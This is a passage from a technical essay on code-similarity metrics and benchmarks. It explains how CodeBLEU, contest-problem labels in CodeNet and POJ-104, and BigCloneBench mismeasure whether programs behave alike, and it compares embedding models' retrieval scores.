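$$CodeBLEU = \alpha \cdot BLEU + \beta \cdot BLEU_{weight} + \gamma \cdot Match_{ast} + \delta \cdot Match_{df}$$

- $BLEU_{weight}$ looks at single tokens only and gives keywords such as `while` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
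- $Match_{ast}$ is the share of the sub-trees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the candidate's. The trees omit their leaves, so names make no difference.
- $Match_{df}$ is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate. A link records that one variable's value comes from another. The method first renames all variables in order of appearance.

Ren and colleagues weighted each of the four parts at 0.25 in their main experiments. In one of their worked examples, the candidate has a wrong type, a wrong variable name, a wrong constant and a missing bracket. It scores 75.43 on BLEU, 74.91 on weighted BLEU, 61.90 on syntax-tree match (13 of 21 sub-trees) and 66.67 on data-flow match (two of three links), which average to a CodeBLEU of 69.73.

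Another example shows why CodeBLEU also compares data flow. A function that should end with `return y` ends with `return x`, which changes its result completely. BLEU is still 95.47 and the syntax-tree match is 100, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable.

Neither structural part of CodeBLEU detects the error in the faulty loop above. Changing `<=` to `<` doesn't affect where any variable's value comes from, and the syntax match ignores the operator because it is a leaf of the tree. Both parts therefore score 1. The weighted token match is 36/37, or 0.97, and CodeBLEU with equal weights is also 0.97, higher than plain BLEU. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 because these brought the score closer to human ratings on average. With those weights, the faulty loop scores 0.99.

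### Structural likeness and behaviour

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, print CodeBLEU scores for four variants that language models made from one program:

| Variant | Same behaviour as the original | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with changes such as new names | yes | 0.706 |
| Near-copy that does something else | no | 0.446 |
| Reimplementation | yes | 0.202 |
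| Different program | no | 0.123 |

The near-copy scores more than twice as high as the equivalent reimplementation. Li and colleagues do not treat this as a fault because they use CodeBLEU to decide whether two programs look alike and test cases to decide whether they behave alike.

Li and colleagues also checked CodeBLEU against human judgment. Two annotators independently labelled 100 variants as structurally similar or dissimilar to their originals, and Li and colleagues tried CodeBLEU thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 for separating the two groups. A threshold of 0.4 worked best, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.94. This is good evidence that CodeBLEU measures structural similarity, although the F1 score is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the threshold on the same 100 variants that they used to score it and had already removed variants that did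 not fit their intended category. For a second dataset they set the threshold at 0.5, which would make a score of 0.446 count as dissimilar instead of similar. The annotators did not judge whether the programs did the same thing, so the study does not validate CodeBLEU as a measure of function.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did test what the programs do. It compared equivalent pairs, each a slow and a fast Python solution to the same problem, with two kinds of non-equivalent pair. One kind paired solutions to different problems. The other paired a program with a copy that had a small automatic edit, kept only if its output differed from the original's on every test input they ran. Each group held 100 pairs, and Dristi and Dwyer repeated the procedure ten times. The mean CodeBLEU was 0.49 for the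 equivalent pairs, 0.17 for solutions to different problems and 0.97 for the edited copies.

CodeBLEU therefore separates equivalent programs from unrelated ones fairly well, by a ratio of almost three to one. Most wrong candidates in an ordinary contest pool are unrelated programs, so the score can look like a reasonable measure of function there. But wrong candidates that are near-copies score higher than equivalent programs.

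Removing common phrases does not solve this. CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU, ignores the most common n-grams in a collection of code, such as the standard opening of a loop. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports that CrystalBLEU scores equivalent pairs about six times as high as other pairs in Java and seven times as high in C++. The "equivalent" programs are solutions to the same problem that pass its unit tests, so this result also depends on the same-problem criterion. Dristi and Dwyer measured a ratio of 8.6 against unrelated programs but only 0.4 against edited copies, a steeper drop than CodeBLEU's.

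They also looked at 1,000 equivalent pairs separately. A measure of function should give them all the same score, but CodeBLEU tended to be higher when the two texts looked more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

### Agreement with human judges

Ren and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings on three tasks: writing code from a description, translating Java to C# and fixing bugs. BLEU's correlations are 0.92 to 0.97. These figures aren't decisive, because each is calculated from the average scores of only three or four systems. On bug fixing, the averages in the paper give BLEU a correlation of 0.98, the same as CodeBLEU's, rather than the reported 0.92.

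On the same bug-fixing task, the weakest system had a BLEU of 90.35 and a CodeBLEU of 80.81, but the programmers rated it only 1.378 on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). A faulty function is usually almost identical to its corrected version, so a system can score highly by changing almost nothing. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) notes that copying the input unchanged can get higher BLEU and CodeBLEU scores with no exact matches.

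BLEU agrees less well with human judgment on individual programs. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, had a developer grade how well 2,250 automatic translations from Java to C# preserved meaning. The grades had a correlation of 0.583 with BLEU. Part of the reason is that BLEU doesn't check the order of matching phrases. If a reference consists of the tokens A B C D, the candidates A B E C D and C D E A B get the same score. In Tran and colleagues' example, A B opens a file, E reads it and C D closes it, so only the first candidate works.

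Such errors may not cancel out when a tester ranks models by their average scores. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) tested this on code generation in *Out of the BLEU*, with developers grading how helpful each answer was. On a set of mostly one-line Python answers, none of six measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, could reliably identify the better model if the models' scores were less than five points apart. On a set of highly uniform classes for a card game, a two-point difference was enough. ChrF, which compares runs of characters instead of tokens, matched the developers' grades better than BLEU or CodeBLEU did.

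### When overlap is useful

Overlap scores still have practical advantages. They require only one reference per query and no labels for the rest of the pool, which matters in a company's codebase, where nobody has sorted the programs by task. They also give partial credit, whereas reciprocal rank and P@10 treat a program that needs one more line the same as a program for an unrelated task. A developer who plans to edit the result would much prefer the program that is one line short.

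Overlap may indicate how much typing that edit would take, but typing is often the smaller part of the work. The faulty loop needs only one extra character, but someone first has to notice that its answer is wrong. Tran and colleagues describe a translated constructor that has a BLEU of 0.673 but does not compile, because the tool split one call across two places. They call finding and correcting the mistake "not trivial".

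The measures do better at detecting copying, where similar text is the relevant evidence. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) tested them on plagiarised and independent pairs of Java programs. CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU ranked the plagiarised pairs above the others more accurately than JPlag, an established plagiarism detector, but less accurately than another tool, Dolos. After comments and import lines were removed from the programs, CrystalBLEU was more accurate overall than Dolos. All the methods were less accurate when the plagiarist had reorganised the functions as well as renaming things. A tester who wants to know whether a search finds copied code could reasonably report CodeBLEU.

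### Comparing programs in two languages

Overlap scores break down if the retrieved program and the reference are in different languages. The summing loop translates almost line by line into Java:

```java
int f(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= n) {
        s += i;
        i += 1;
    }
    return s;
}
```

The Java program's BLEU against the Python original is exactly 0 without smoothing, because Java's types, brackets and semicolons interrupt every run of four tokens that the two programs would otherwise share. The faulty Python loop scores 0.89 against the same reference.

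CodeBLEU has further difficulties when it compares code across languages. Its keyword list is specific to one language, and the syntax trees for two languages come from different grammars, which often name the same construction differently. The data-flow part transfers best between languages because it discards variable names and keeps only the links between values.

Translation researchers avoid the problem by comparing code in the same language. Ren and colleagues scored Java-to-C# translations against the C# code of projects that exist in both languages. A cross-language retrieval test would likewise need a reference in the target language for every query. Scores for different target languages would still be hard to compare, since two unrelated Java programs probably share more standard phrases than two unrelated Python programs.

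## Whether programs for the same problem are equivalent

A contest problem specifies a set $D$ of allowed inputs and, for each input $x$ in $D$, a set $A(x)$ of acceptable outputs. A program $p$ solves the problem if $p(x) \in A(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$. $D$ is usually too large to test every input. In the card game, even four cards with numbers from 1 to 100 allow 100 million inputs. The judge therefore runs the program on a short list of tests and accepts it if every output is acceptable.

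A tester who starts from the fact that two people submitted programs to the same problem, and concludes that the programs do the same thing, is making a chain of inferences:

$$\text{submitted} \to \text{accepted} \to \text{correct on } D \to \text{same outputs on } D \to \text{same outputs everywhere}$$

Every arrow can fail.

### Where the chain breaks

People submit programs that don't work. A contestant who types `range(1,N)` instead of `range(0,N)` in the Python card program leaves out Alice's best card and gets "wrong answer", but the archive still lists the program under the card game.

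Accepted programs can also be wrong if the tests are weak. Suppose a contestant puts the cards into a Python set before sorting them, which removes repeated numbers. The program is right for 5, 1, 8 and 3, but for two cards that both show 4 it prints 4 instead of 0. The judge accepts the program if no test repeats a number. Flawed tests can also reject correct programs. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) mentions that OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, partly for this reason.

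Correct programs can print different things when $A(x)$ has more than one member. Suppose a problem asks for any divisor of a composite number $n$ other than 1 and $n$. One program prints the smallest and another prints the largest. For 12 they print 2 and 6, and they agree only when $n$ is the square of a prime. This difference is probably harmless for most uses of code search, since a developer who needs some divisor could use either program. If anything, it is a reason not to use identical output as the standard.

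The last arrow concerns inputs that the problem does not allow, such as a first line that gives the wrong number of cards. If the first line is 2 but the second lists the cards 1, 5 and 3, Guo and colleagues' three card programs print different answers. The Ruby program prints 3, the Python program 2 and the Java program 4.

### Judging on allowed inputs only

It is fair to exclude such inputs, and the card programs are then nearly equivalent. The problem statement that Guo and colleagues print gives no upper limit for the numbers on the cards. The Java program stores each number in 32 bits, so it stops with an error on a card above 2,147,483,647, while the Ruby and Python programs keep running. If no card exceeds that limit, the Java program gives the right answer even when a player's total is too large to store, because Java's arithmetic wraps round and the true difference between the totals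 always lies between zero and the largest card. Contest problems normally state a limit, and with a reasonable one the three programs compute the same number for every allowed input.

The programs' outputs still differ, because the Ruby and Python programs print a newline after the answer and the Java program does not. Whether this matters depends on the judge. CodeNet's verdicts include "presentation error" as well as wrong answer.

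So the reply works if the tester knows $D$ and has a rule for comparing outputs, which isn't always the case. Puri and colleagues point out that POJ-104, the older collection of student programs, comes without its problem statements. The two digit-extracting programs that Ye and colleagues showed from that dataset differ on numbers with leading zeros, and nothing in the dataset shows whether such numbers are allowed.

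The reply also limits the conclusions a score can support. An engineer searching for a known kind of vulnerability often cares most about malformed input, because attackers send it. For that engineer, programs that agree only on well-formed input are not interchangeable. Restricting the inputs also doesn't address rejected submissions or incorrect programs that passed weak tests, since both give wrong answers on inputs the problem allows.

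### Equivalent programs filed under different problems

The same-problem criterion also counts a program written for any other problem as irrelevant. This is wrong when an archive lists the same task as two problems, as POJ-104 does with problems 26 and 62.

A problem can also be a special case of another. In the card game with two cards, Alice takes the larger and Bob the smaller, so the answer is the difference between the numbers. Every correct card-game program can therefore solve the problem "print the difference between two numbers" if a 2 is added as the first line of input. The reverse does not hold, because a program that subtracts two numbers can't handle five cards. Relevance should run in only one direction here, but same-problem labels are symmetric.

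Two problems may also pose the same task with different limits, such as 100 cards in one and a million in the other. A fast solution passes both, but a slow one passes only the easier version.

It is hard to say how common these cases are among contest problems. CoSQA+ is a dataset for code search with English queries. Gong and colleagues (2026), cited by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, found that 36.7% of its code fragments that satisfy at least one query satisfy two or more. English queries are vaguer than contest problems, so the share for contests is probably much lower. A few twin problems among thousands would barely change an average score, but they could badly distort the results for the queries they affect.

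### CodeNet's own audit

Puri and colleagues report that CodeNet contains 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems. The judges accepted 53.6% of them and marked 29.5% as wrong answers. Puri and colleagues attribute the remaining 17% to limits on running time and memory, though their list of verdicts also includes programs that fail to compile or crash.

Given these figures, if a tester drew two submissions to the same problem without checking their verdicts, and the verdicts were independent, both programs would be accepted only about 29% of the time. The true figure is likely somewhat higher, because accepted programs cluster in easy problems. Some rejected programs compute the right answer but run too slowly.

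Many wrong submissions are drafts of correct ones. IBM Research's *Kickstarting AI for Code* suggests using the records to follow a submission as its author turns it from a failing program into an accepted one. The two versions may differ by a single character and behave differently, but under the bare same-problem criterion each is a relevant result for the other. Puri and colleagues note that programs one token apart may behave very differently and so do not count as similar. But they define similar programs as ones that solve the same problem, which excludes the faulty draft only if solving a problem requires more than being submitted for it.

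The remedy is to keep only accepted submissions, as Venuta and colleagues do. Guo and colleagues write that each of their 50,868 programs "solves" one of 4,053 problems, which suggests that they used accepted submissions, but they do not state that they removed the others. This is an important omission because nearly half the programs in an unfiltered sample of CodeNet would be rejected submissions. Their pool probably also contains some repeated problems, since 4,053 is the total number of problems in CodeNet, including those that appear more than once.

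#### Near-duplicate programs

To find near-duplicate programs, Puri and colleagues followed a method from Allamanis (2018), *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication*. They computed the Jaccard index both with and without repeated tokens, leaving out comments and preprocessor directives. With repeats, if token $t$ occurs $m_A(t)$ times in one program and $m_B(t)$ times in the other, the index is

$$J = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_A(t),\, m_B(t))}{\sum_t \max(m_A(t),\, m_B(t))}$$

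The Python card program has 65 tokens. The faulty copy with `range(1,N)` has one fewer `0` and one more `1`, so the index counting repeats is 64/66, or 0.97, well above the threshold of 0.8. The index for distinct tokens is exactly 1, because both programs contain a `0` and a `1` elsewhere. By either measure the two are near-duplicates, although only one gives the right answer. The index also doesn't depend on token order, so replacing `a-b` with `b-a` doesn't change it.

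Removing near-duplicates stops a model from scoring well by finding trivial copies of the query, but it also removes many pairs of programs that have similar text and different behaviour. Those pairs would show whether a model's vectors reflect text or behaviour. A tester who wants such pairs in a cleaned pool has to add them back.

Whether to remove duplicates should depend on the intended application, as Allamanis proposes. A tool for finding copied code will encounter duplicates in use, and its users want to find them. In a test of whether a model recognises the same function in different text, duplicates mostly add easy hits.

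#### Duplicate problems

Puri and colleagues looked for repeated problems in two passes. They first ran fdupes, a program that finds identical files, on the problem description pages. They then counted pairs of near-duplicate programs across problems and linked any two problems that shared more pairs than a set threshold. They treated each connected group of problems as a cluster of possible duplicates and read the descriptions to check.

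The second pass works because contestants reuse their own code on familiar problems, so it can catch a duplicate with a reworded description. It is likely to miss duplicates that few people solved with the same code, and special cases of other problems that use a different input format.

From the cleaned material they made four ready-made sets:

| Set | Problems | Programs | Programs per problem |
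|---|---|---|---|
| C++1000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| C++1400 | 1,400 | 420,000 | 300 |
| Python800 | 800 | 240,000 | 300 |
| Java250 | 250 | 75,000 | 300 |

Besides near-duplicate programs, Puri and colleagues left out duplicate problems, programs with a lot of dead code (code that can never affect the result) and any that their analysis tools could not process. They do not list the judge's verdict among their filters.

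One experiment suggests that the cleaning was worthwhile. Puri and colleagues trained the same network from the MISIM system on C++1000 and on GCJ-297, the Google Code Jam dataset, and tested both versions on POJ-104. The version trained on GCJ-297 scored 10% higher on held-out programs from its own dataset but 12% lower on POJ-104. This would fit with duplicates having inflated the first score, but GCJ-297 is also far less balanced, and the experiment can't separate the effects of duplicates and imbalance.

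The cleaned sets still seem to contain problems that are hard to tell apart. Puri and colleagues trained a model to identify the problem that each C++ program solves, and found some problems with similar solutions. Removing one of them improved the model's results on the other. They also noticed that some contestants paste the same constants and data structures into everything they submit, often without using them, so solutions to unrelated problems share a good deal of text.

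### What POJ-104 leaves out

POJ-104 has 52,000 programs. Puri and colleagues report that it lacks verdicts, problem statements and instructions for running the programs, and that its files do not record which programs are in C and which are in C++. Some submissions are near-duplicates, though a smaller share than in other datasets.

The most important information missing from POJ-104 is the judge's verdicts. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul list it among the datasets that an online judge has validated. Its programs do come from a judging site, but users of the dataset can't look up the verdict on any of them. Without the original tests, users can only check the programs by reconstructing each problem from its solutions, writing new tests and running everything.

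Problems 26 and 62, which are identical, can cause harm in training data as well as in a retrieval pool. Lu and colleagues use 64 of the 104 problems for training, and if they assigned the problems in numerical order, both 26 and 62 are among them. Fine-tuning would then push the vectors of the 500 programs for one problem away from those of the 500 for the other, though all of them do the same job. A model could learn to separate them only from incidental differences in style. A zero-shot test avoids this harm because the model never trains on the labels.

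### BigCloneBench, the other large source of labels

Lu and colleagues include a second dataset for finding duplicated code, BigCloneBench, whose Java methods come from real projects instead of contests. Its makers chose 43 common tasks, such as "copy file" or "connect to FTP server", and searched 25,000 projects for methods that might perform them. Human judges then looked at one method at a time and decided whether it performed the task. A computer labelled every pair of methods with the same task as clones, and nobody checked the pairs themselves. For "copy file", 6 example functions and 3,084 other methods produced 4,772,505 pairs. The dataset has about 8.9 million clone pairs in total.

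The judges' instructions allowed a method to do things besides the task, related or not. A method that uploads a file to a server can therefore count as copying a file, which makes it a clone of every other method that copies a file at any point.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul first raised doubts about these labels in 2022, with a study of pairs from a single task. Their larger audit sampled 406 pairs across all 43 tasks from the category with the least similar text. This category makes up 95% of the clones. Each judged every pair independently, counting two methods as similar only if they shared their main purpose, and they then discussed the 42 pairs on which they disagreed. They found 27 pairs similar and 379 not. Weighting the tasks by size, they estimate that 93.9% of the labels in this category are wrong (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). If all 42 disputed pairs count as clones,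 the estimate falls to 84.4%.

The figure depends on how strict the definition of similar function is, and counting any shared task as similar function would make it much lower. The dataset would still be unreliable, because both reviewers concluded that 219 of the 779 methods in the 406 pairs did not perform their labelled task at all. In one pair labelled "transpose a matrix", one method computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

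Pairing methods compounds such mistakes because both methods in a pair must qualify. Both reviewers agreed that the named task was the main purpose of about 24% of the 779 methods. In random pairs from such a collection, both methods would qualify only about 6% of the time.

A program can easily score highly on these labels without recognising what code does. Only about 3% of the labelled pairs in the released dataset are non-clones, so a program that always answers "clone" has an F1 score of 98.4%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe a study by Yu and colleagues (2022) in which a linear model that only matches identifier names, such as those of variables and functions, did about as well as leading neural networks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, the F1 scores of three neural systems fell by 16% to 27%.

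The way BigCloneBench's makers found their methods may explain part of this. The search for "copy file" used terms such as `FileUtils.copyFile` and `getChannel`, so methods with that label are bound to share some names. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues report that RoBERTa, a model pretrained on ordinary text, reached an F1 score of 91.3 after fine-tuning, against 95.2 for UniXcoder, on the version of BigCloneBench that Lu and colleagues distribute.

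That version has another problem, similar to one with the same-problem criterion. It contains 1,170,339 non-clone pairs, while the early version of BigCloneBench had only 258,574, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no explanation for the extra pairs. They suspect that someone assumed methods with different tasks could not be clones. But at least 77 of the methods labelled "copy directory" call a function named `copyFile`, and the original judges had labelled 19 methods as both copying a file and copying a directory.

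### How much of this carries over to contest programs

Contest datasets avoid the main fault of BigCloneBench, where two pieces of code can share a label merely because both copy a file as part of some other task. A contest submission is a complete program with a single purpose. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend contest datasets for large-scale work for similar reasons, but they add that the usual assumption, that solutions to the same problem are similar and solutions to different problems are not, may fail and needs checking.

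They also compared the labels with the cosines from seven recent embedding models, using the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen pair labelled as similar has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair labelled as different. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for BigCloneBench, depending on the model, and between 0.94 and 1 for six other datasets, most of them made from judged submissions.

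Agreement between the contest labels and the vectors does not prove that the labels are sound. If both mostly track a problem's topic, they will agree whether or not either tracks the programs' behaviour. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul use the cosines only to spot suspicious datasets, and they base their error rate on the pairs they read.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Even a correct label records only whether two programs solve the same problem, not how they solve it. In a card-game problem, one program may sort the cards, another may count how many cards show each number and work down from the highest, and a third may search the whole table for the largest card at every turn. All three get the label 1 for each other, so one can't tell from a score whether a model places them together because they do the same thing or keeps them apart because they work differently.

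The two programs also differ in speed. The difference is unnoticeable with 100 cards, but with a million, sorting takes roughly 20 million comparisons and the repeated search about 500 billion. A developer looking for a faster replacement wants the same function at a different speed, while one who needs code to translate may want the same algorithm. CodeNet records the running time and memory use of its submissions, so a tester could build either distinction into the labels. The judge's verdict is a poor substitute for such labels because it mixes speed with correctness. A judge with large tests would reject the repeated search even though it is right on every input.

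Under the same-problem criterion, a program gets no credit for doing only part of what another program does. For example, a program that prints Alice's score instead of the difference needs only one more subtraction to solve the problem. If the tester keeps only accepted submissions, this program is left out of the pool unless another problem asks for Alice's score. In that case it counts as irrelevant, just as a program that draws a calendar would.

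Some small datasets have finer labels. For SeSaMe, a dataset that Kamp and colleagues published in 2019, eight judges rated 857 pairs of Java methods separately for their goals, operations and effects, and could agree, disagree or agree with conditions. FEMPD, which Higo published in 2024, uses a more literal definition of equivalence. Each method in a pair must pass the other's tests, and three people then check the pair by hand. FEMPD has 1,342 equivalent pairs.

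### Why testers use it anyway

Java250 alone contains 11.2 million pairs of programs for the same problem, more than 8,000 times as many as FEMPD, and nobody had to read the programs to label them. A Ruby program and a Java program can also share a label without anyone having to know both languages. CodeNet covers 55 languages, though six account for 95% of the submissions.

A benchmark has to use some substitute for equivalence because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Testing is the practical alternative, and contest archives already contain many tested programs. CodeNet, for example, has 7.46 million submissions that compiled and passed a judge's tests. Passing the same problem's tests is better evidence of shared behaviour than two similar comments or one annotator's opinion.

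Random label errors do limited harm to comparisons between models because they lower every model's score by roughly similar amounts. Errors that correlate with textual similarity are more serious. If the pool contains failed drafts labeled 1, they raise the score of a model that relies on textual similarity and lower the score of a model that detects the mistakes.

An audit like Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's would be easier for contest programs than it was for BigCloneBench. By their formula, a random sample of about 385 pairs is enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points. Contest submissions are complete programs, so an auditor could run both programs in each pair on thousands of new inputs and compare the outputs, taking extra care with problems that accept several answers. CodeNet supplies sample inputs and outputs for only 51% of its problems, but those problems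 account for 98.5% of the submissions. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul write that no alternative to BigCloneBench has been scrutinized as thoroughly, so there is no comparable error rate for same-problem labels.

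## What models score on same-problem retrieval

The best model scored about 20 out of 100 on the test that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2022. By 2026 the best models scored 99 or 100 on another test with programs from the same archive, CodeNet. The models improved greatly in those four years, but the newer test is also much easier.

### The first scores

Guo and colleagues compared UniXcoder with four older models. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT learned mainly by filling in hidden tokens, and GraphCodeBERT also used data flow. PLBART and CodeT5 learned to restore damaged text. None of these tasks directly trains the single vector that represents a whole program. Later the same year, Li and colleagues ran the test on SCodeR, the model from their paper on soft labels.

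| Model | Overall MAP | MAP, Python queries and candidates |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.94 | 14.39 |
| CodeT5-base | 7.81 | 17.83 |
| PLBART | 8.25 | 19.55 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.17 | 19.34 |
| UniXcoder | 20.45 | 30.15 |
| SCodeR | 23.57 | 33.02 |

A random ordering would score a MAP of about 0.1 on a pool like this, so a score of 20 is well above chance. UniXcoder's relative lead is smaller within one language than overall because six of the nine language pairs in the overall average are cross-language, and the older models found very few matches in those pairs.

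Guo and colleagues tested what contributed to UniXcoder's score by training versions that each left out one component. The overall score fell to 13.73 without contrastive learning, which trains the model to place two encodings of the same code close together and other code farther away. It fell to 12.81 without comments, but only to 17.06 without syntax trees.

Removing only the training task in which the model generates a function's comment from the function's vector lowered the score to 18.03. The other five points or so presumably come from comments shown alongside the code in the remaining tasks. A comment usually names a function's purpose, as in "Sort a given list", so training on comments should encourage similar vectors for programs with the same purpose. This helps the model find solutions to the same problem, but it helps less in detecting wrong solutions, since a faulty sorting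 function tends to have the same comment as a working one.

SCodeR starts from UniXcoder and scores 3.12 points higher. Li and colleagues trained it to match functions with their comments, and statements such as loops with the rest of the function. They also used networks that read two items together to estimate how closely related the supposedly unrelated examples were, so that training would not push similar ones too far apart. Their example is a pair of programs, one that sorts in ascending order and one in descending order. These programs give different outputs for almost any list, so this kind of training could improve same-problem retrieval while making the vectors less sensitive to behaviour.

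### One model, 30 points or 72

*Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a MAP of 71.86 for UniXcoder, more than twice the 30.15 that Guo and colleagues found for Python. Both groups used Python programs from CodeNet and averaged UniXcoder's last hidden states.

The difference comes mostly from the pools. Liu and colleagues used 9,987 programs for 48 problems, or about 208 per problem. Guo and colleagues' 15,594 Python programs come from a set of 4,053 problems, or about four per problem. A query therefore has about 207 right answers in the first pool and about three in the second, while the number of wrong candidates differs much less.

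Suppose that a share $t$ of the relevant programs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones have a cosine with the query above some threshold. With $R$ relevant and $W$ wrong candidates, the precision above that threshold is

$$\frac{Rt}{Rt + Wf}$$

A model might place half of the relevant programs and only one in a thousand wrong programs above the threshold. In Guo and colleagues' pool, it would retrieve 1.5 relevant programs and about 16 wrong ones, a precision of 9%. In Liu and colleagues' pool, it would retrieve about 104 relevant programs and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 91%, even though its vectors separate relevant programs from wrong ones equally well in both pools.

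Having fewer problems probably also raises scores. In a set of 4,053, many other problems are likely to require sorting a list and adding up parts of it, as the card game does, but in a set of 48 there may be none.

GraphCodeBERT fits this account less well, because its score rose only from 19.34 to 23.08. Near-duplicates are one possible reason. If a query has three right answers and one is almost a copy of the query, ranking that copy first gives an AP of at least 0.33. With 207 right answers, the same hit adds less than 0.01. Much of GraphCodeBERT's original score may have come from such hits, since Guo and colleagues do not report removing near-duplicates. The two groups may also have computed its vectors differently.

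Liu and colleagues built a new pool because they had trained their own model, CodeExecutor, on CodeNet submissions. CodeExecutor predicts, line by line, what a program would do when run. They gave each program a test case, had CodeExecutor predict the output, and sorted the candidates by how closely their predicted outputs matched the query's. The score rose to 79.13 with UniXcoder and to 55.94 with GraphCodeBERT, which suggests that the vectors alone lacked useful information about outputs. Some of the gain may instead come from shared inputs. Contest problems have different input formats, so each program presumably received an input from its own problem, and programs for the same problem could have received the same one.

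### POJ-104 without fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues set up POJ-104 to test fine-tuned models. In their 2025 study of functional consistency, Li and colleagues also ran it on models they had not fine-tuned. The scores are MAP@R.

| Model | Parameters | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 2.55 | 82.67 |
| Code Llama | 34 billion | 28.6 | |
| UniXcoder | 126 million | 29.9 | 90.64 |
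| BGE-M3 | 560 million | 42.85 | 71.75 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | 42.9 | |
| Embedding-2 | undisclosed | 62.25 | |
| text-embedding-3-large | undisclosed | 71.75 | |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | undisclosed | 73.25 | |
| bge-en-icl | not listed | 90.76 | 94.30 |

The general text embedding model bge-en-icl, without tuning on POJ-104, does as well as a fine-tuned UniXcoder. Size isn't the main explanation, since Code Llama has about 270 times as many parameters as UniXcoder and scores slightly below it. Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder are models for writing code, whereas bge-en-icl and the two OpenAI models (those with "text-embedding" in their names) are embedding models.

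UniXcoder's score of 29.9 may be too low. Li and colleagues used the special token's state instead of the average that Guo and colleagues recommend for this model. UniXcoder's training on code also did not include C or C++, the languages of POJ-104.

Li and colleagues conclude that POJ-104 has become too simple to assess embedding models. Another result of theirs, on the much larger xCodeEval collection of contest programs, supports this. There bge-en-icl reached a top-50 accuracy of only 32.45, which rose to 42.25 after tuning on that dataset. The metric differs from the one used on POJ-104, but top-50 accuracy is normally more lenient. A score of 90 on POJ-104, with its 24 test problems, is a poor guide to how well a model will perform on a larger and more varied pool.

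### Seventeen models on four datasets

Venuta and colleagues published the broadest comparison in June 2026. They tested 23 versions of 17 models, ranging from 110 million to 30 billion parameters, on more than 300,000 pieces of code in Python, Java, JavaScript, C++ and C#. They compared every query with every candidate, without the approximate indexes that speed up large searches, so that the scores would depend only on the vectors.

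They left out keyword methods such as BM25 because an earlier study had found neural models better at this task. This is a gap, because a keyword score would have shown how well a method can retrieve code using shared vocabulary alone.

Two of the four datasets consist of contest submissions. The CodeNet part has 250 problems per language, each with one query and 299 right answers. In the xCodeEval part, the queries are the official reference solutions and the candidates are accepted submissions. Venuta and colleagues dropped queries with fewer than 50 right answers, which left 672 queries and 58,667 candidates across the five languages. Each remaining query has 82 right answers on average, so filling the first 50 results with right answers is harder than on CodeNet.

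BigCloneBench contains methods from real Java projects. The fourth dataset, MultiPL-E, contains solutions that a language model wrote, including incorrect ones. Venuta and colleagues report P@50 for every dataset except MultiPL-E, where they use P@20. They also tried cut-offs of 1, 10 and 20, and the models ranked in much the same order.

The table gives P@50, in percent, for 11 of the 23 versions.

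| Model | CodeNet Python | CodeNet Java | CodeNet C++ | xCodeEval Python | xCodeEval Java | xCodeEval JavaScript | xCodeEval C++ | xCodeEval C# | BigCloneBench Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 28 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 55 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 41 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 7 | 24 | 7 | 13 | 66 |
| CodeT5, 220M | 45 | 25 | 17 | 24 | 11 | 31 | 9 | 22 | 70 |
| UniXcoder | 63 | 50 | 22 | 36 | 18 | 48 | 16 | 29 | 46 |
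| Code Llama, 7B | 44 | 22 | 18 | 24 | 10 | 37 | 13 | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 52 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 8 | 35 | 11 | 19 | 51 |
| CodeRankEmbed | 80 | 70 | 33 | 58 | 34 | 66 | 19 | 47 | 38 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 95 | 86 | 87 | 83 | 60 | 87 | 72 | 76 | 37 |
| CodeXEmbed, 2B | 98 | 94 | 99 | 93 | 79 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | 97 | 97 | 98 | 80 | 93 | 77 | 92 | 90 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 91 | 98 | 87 | 98 | 98 | 38 |

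Training affects scores on this task far more than model size does. Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing code, is fifty times as large as the smaller Qwen3-Embedding, but it scores 52 on Python CodeNet, compared with 97 for the embedding model. Venuta and colleagues attribute the difference to contrastive training for retrieval. Guo and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since UniXcoder lost a third of its score without contrastive learning.

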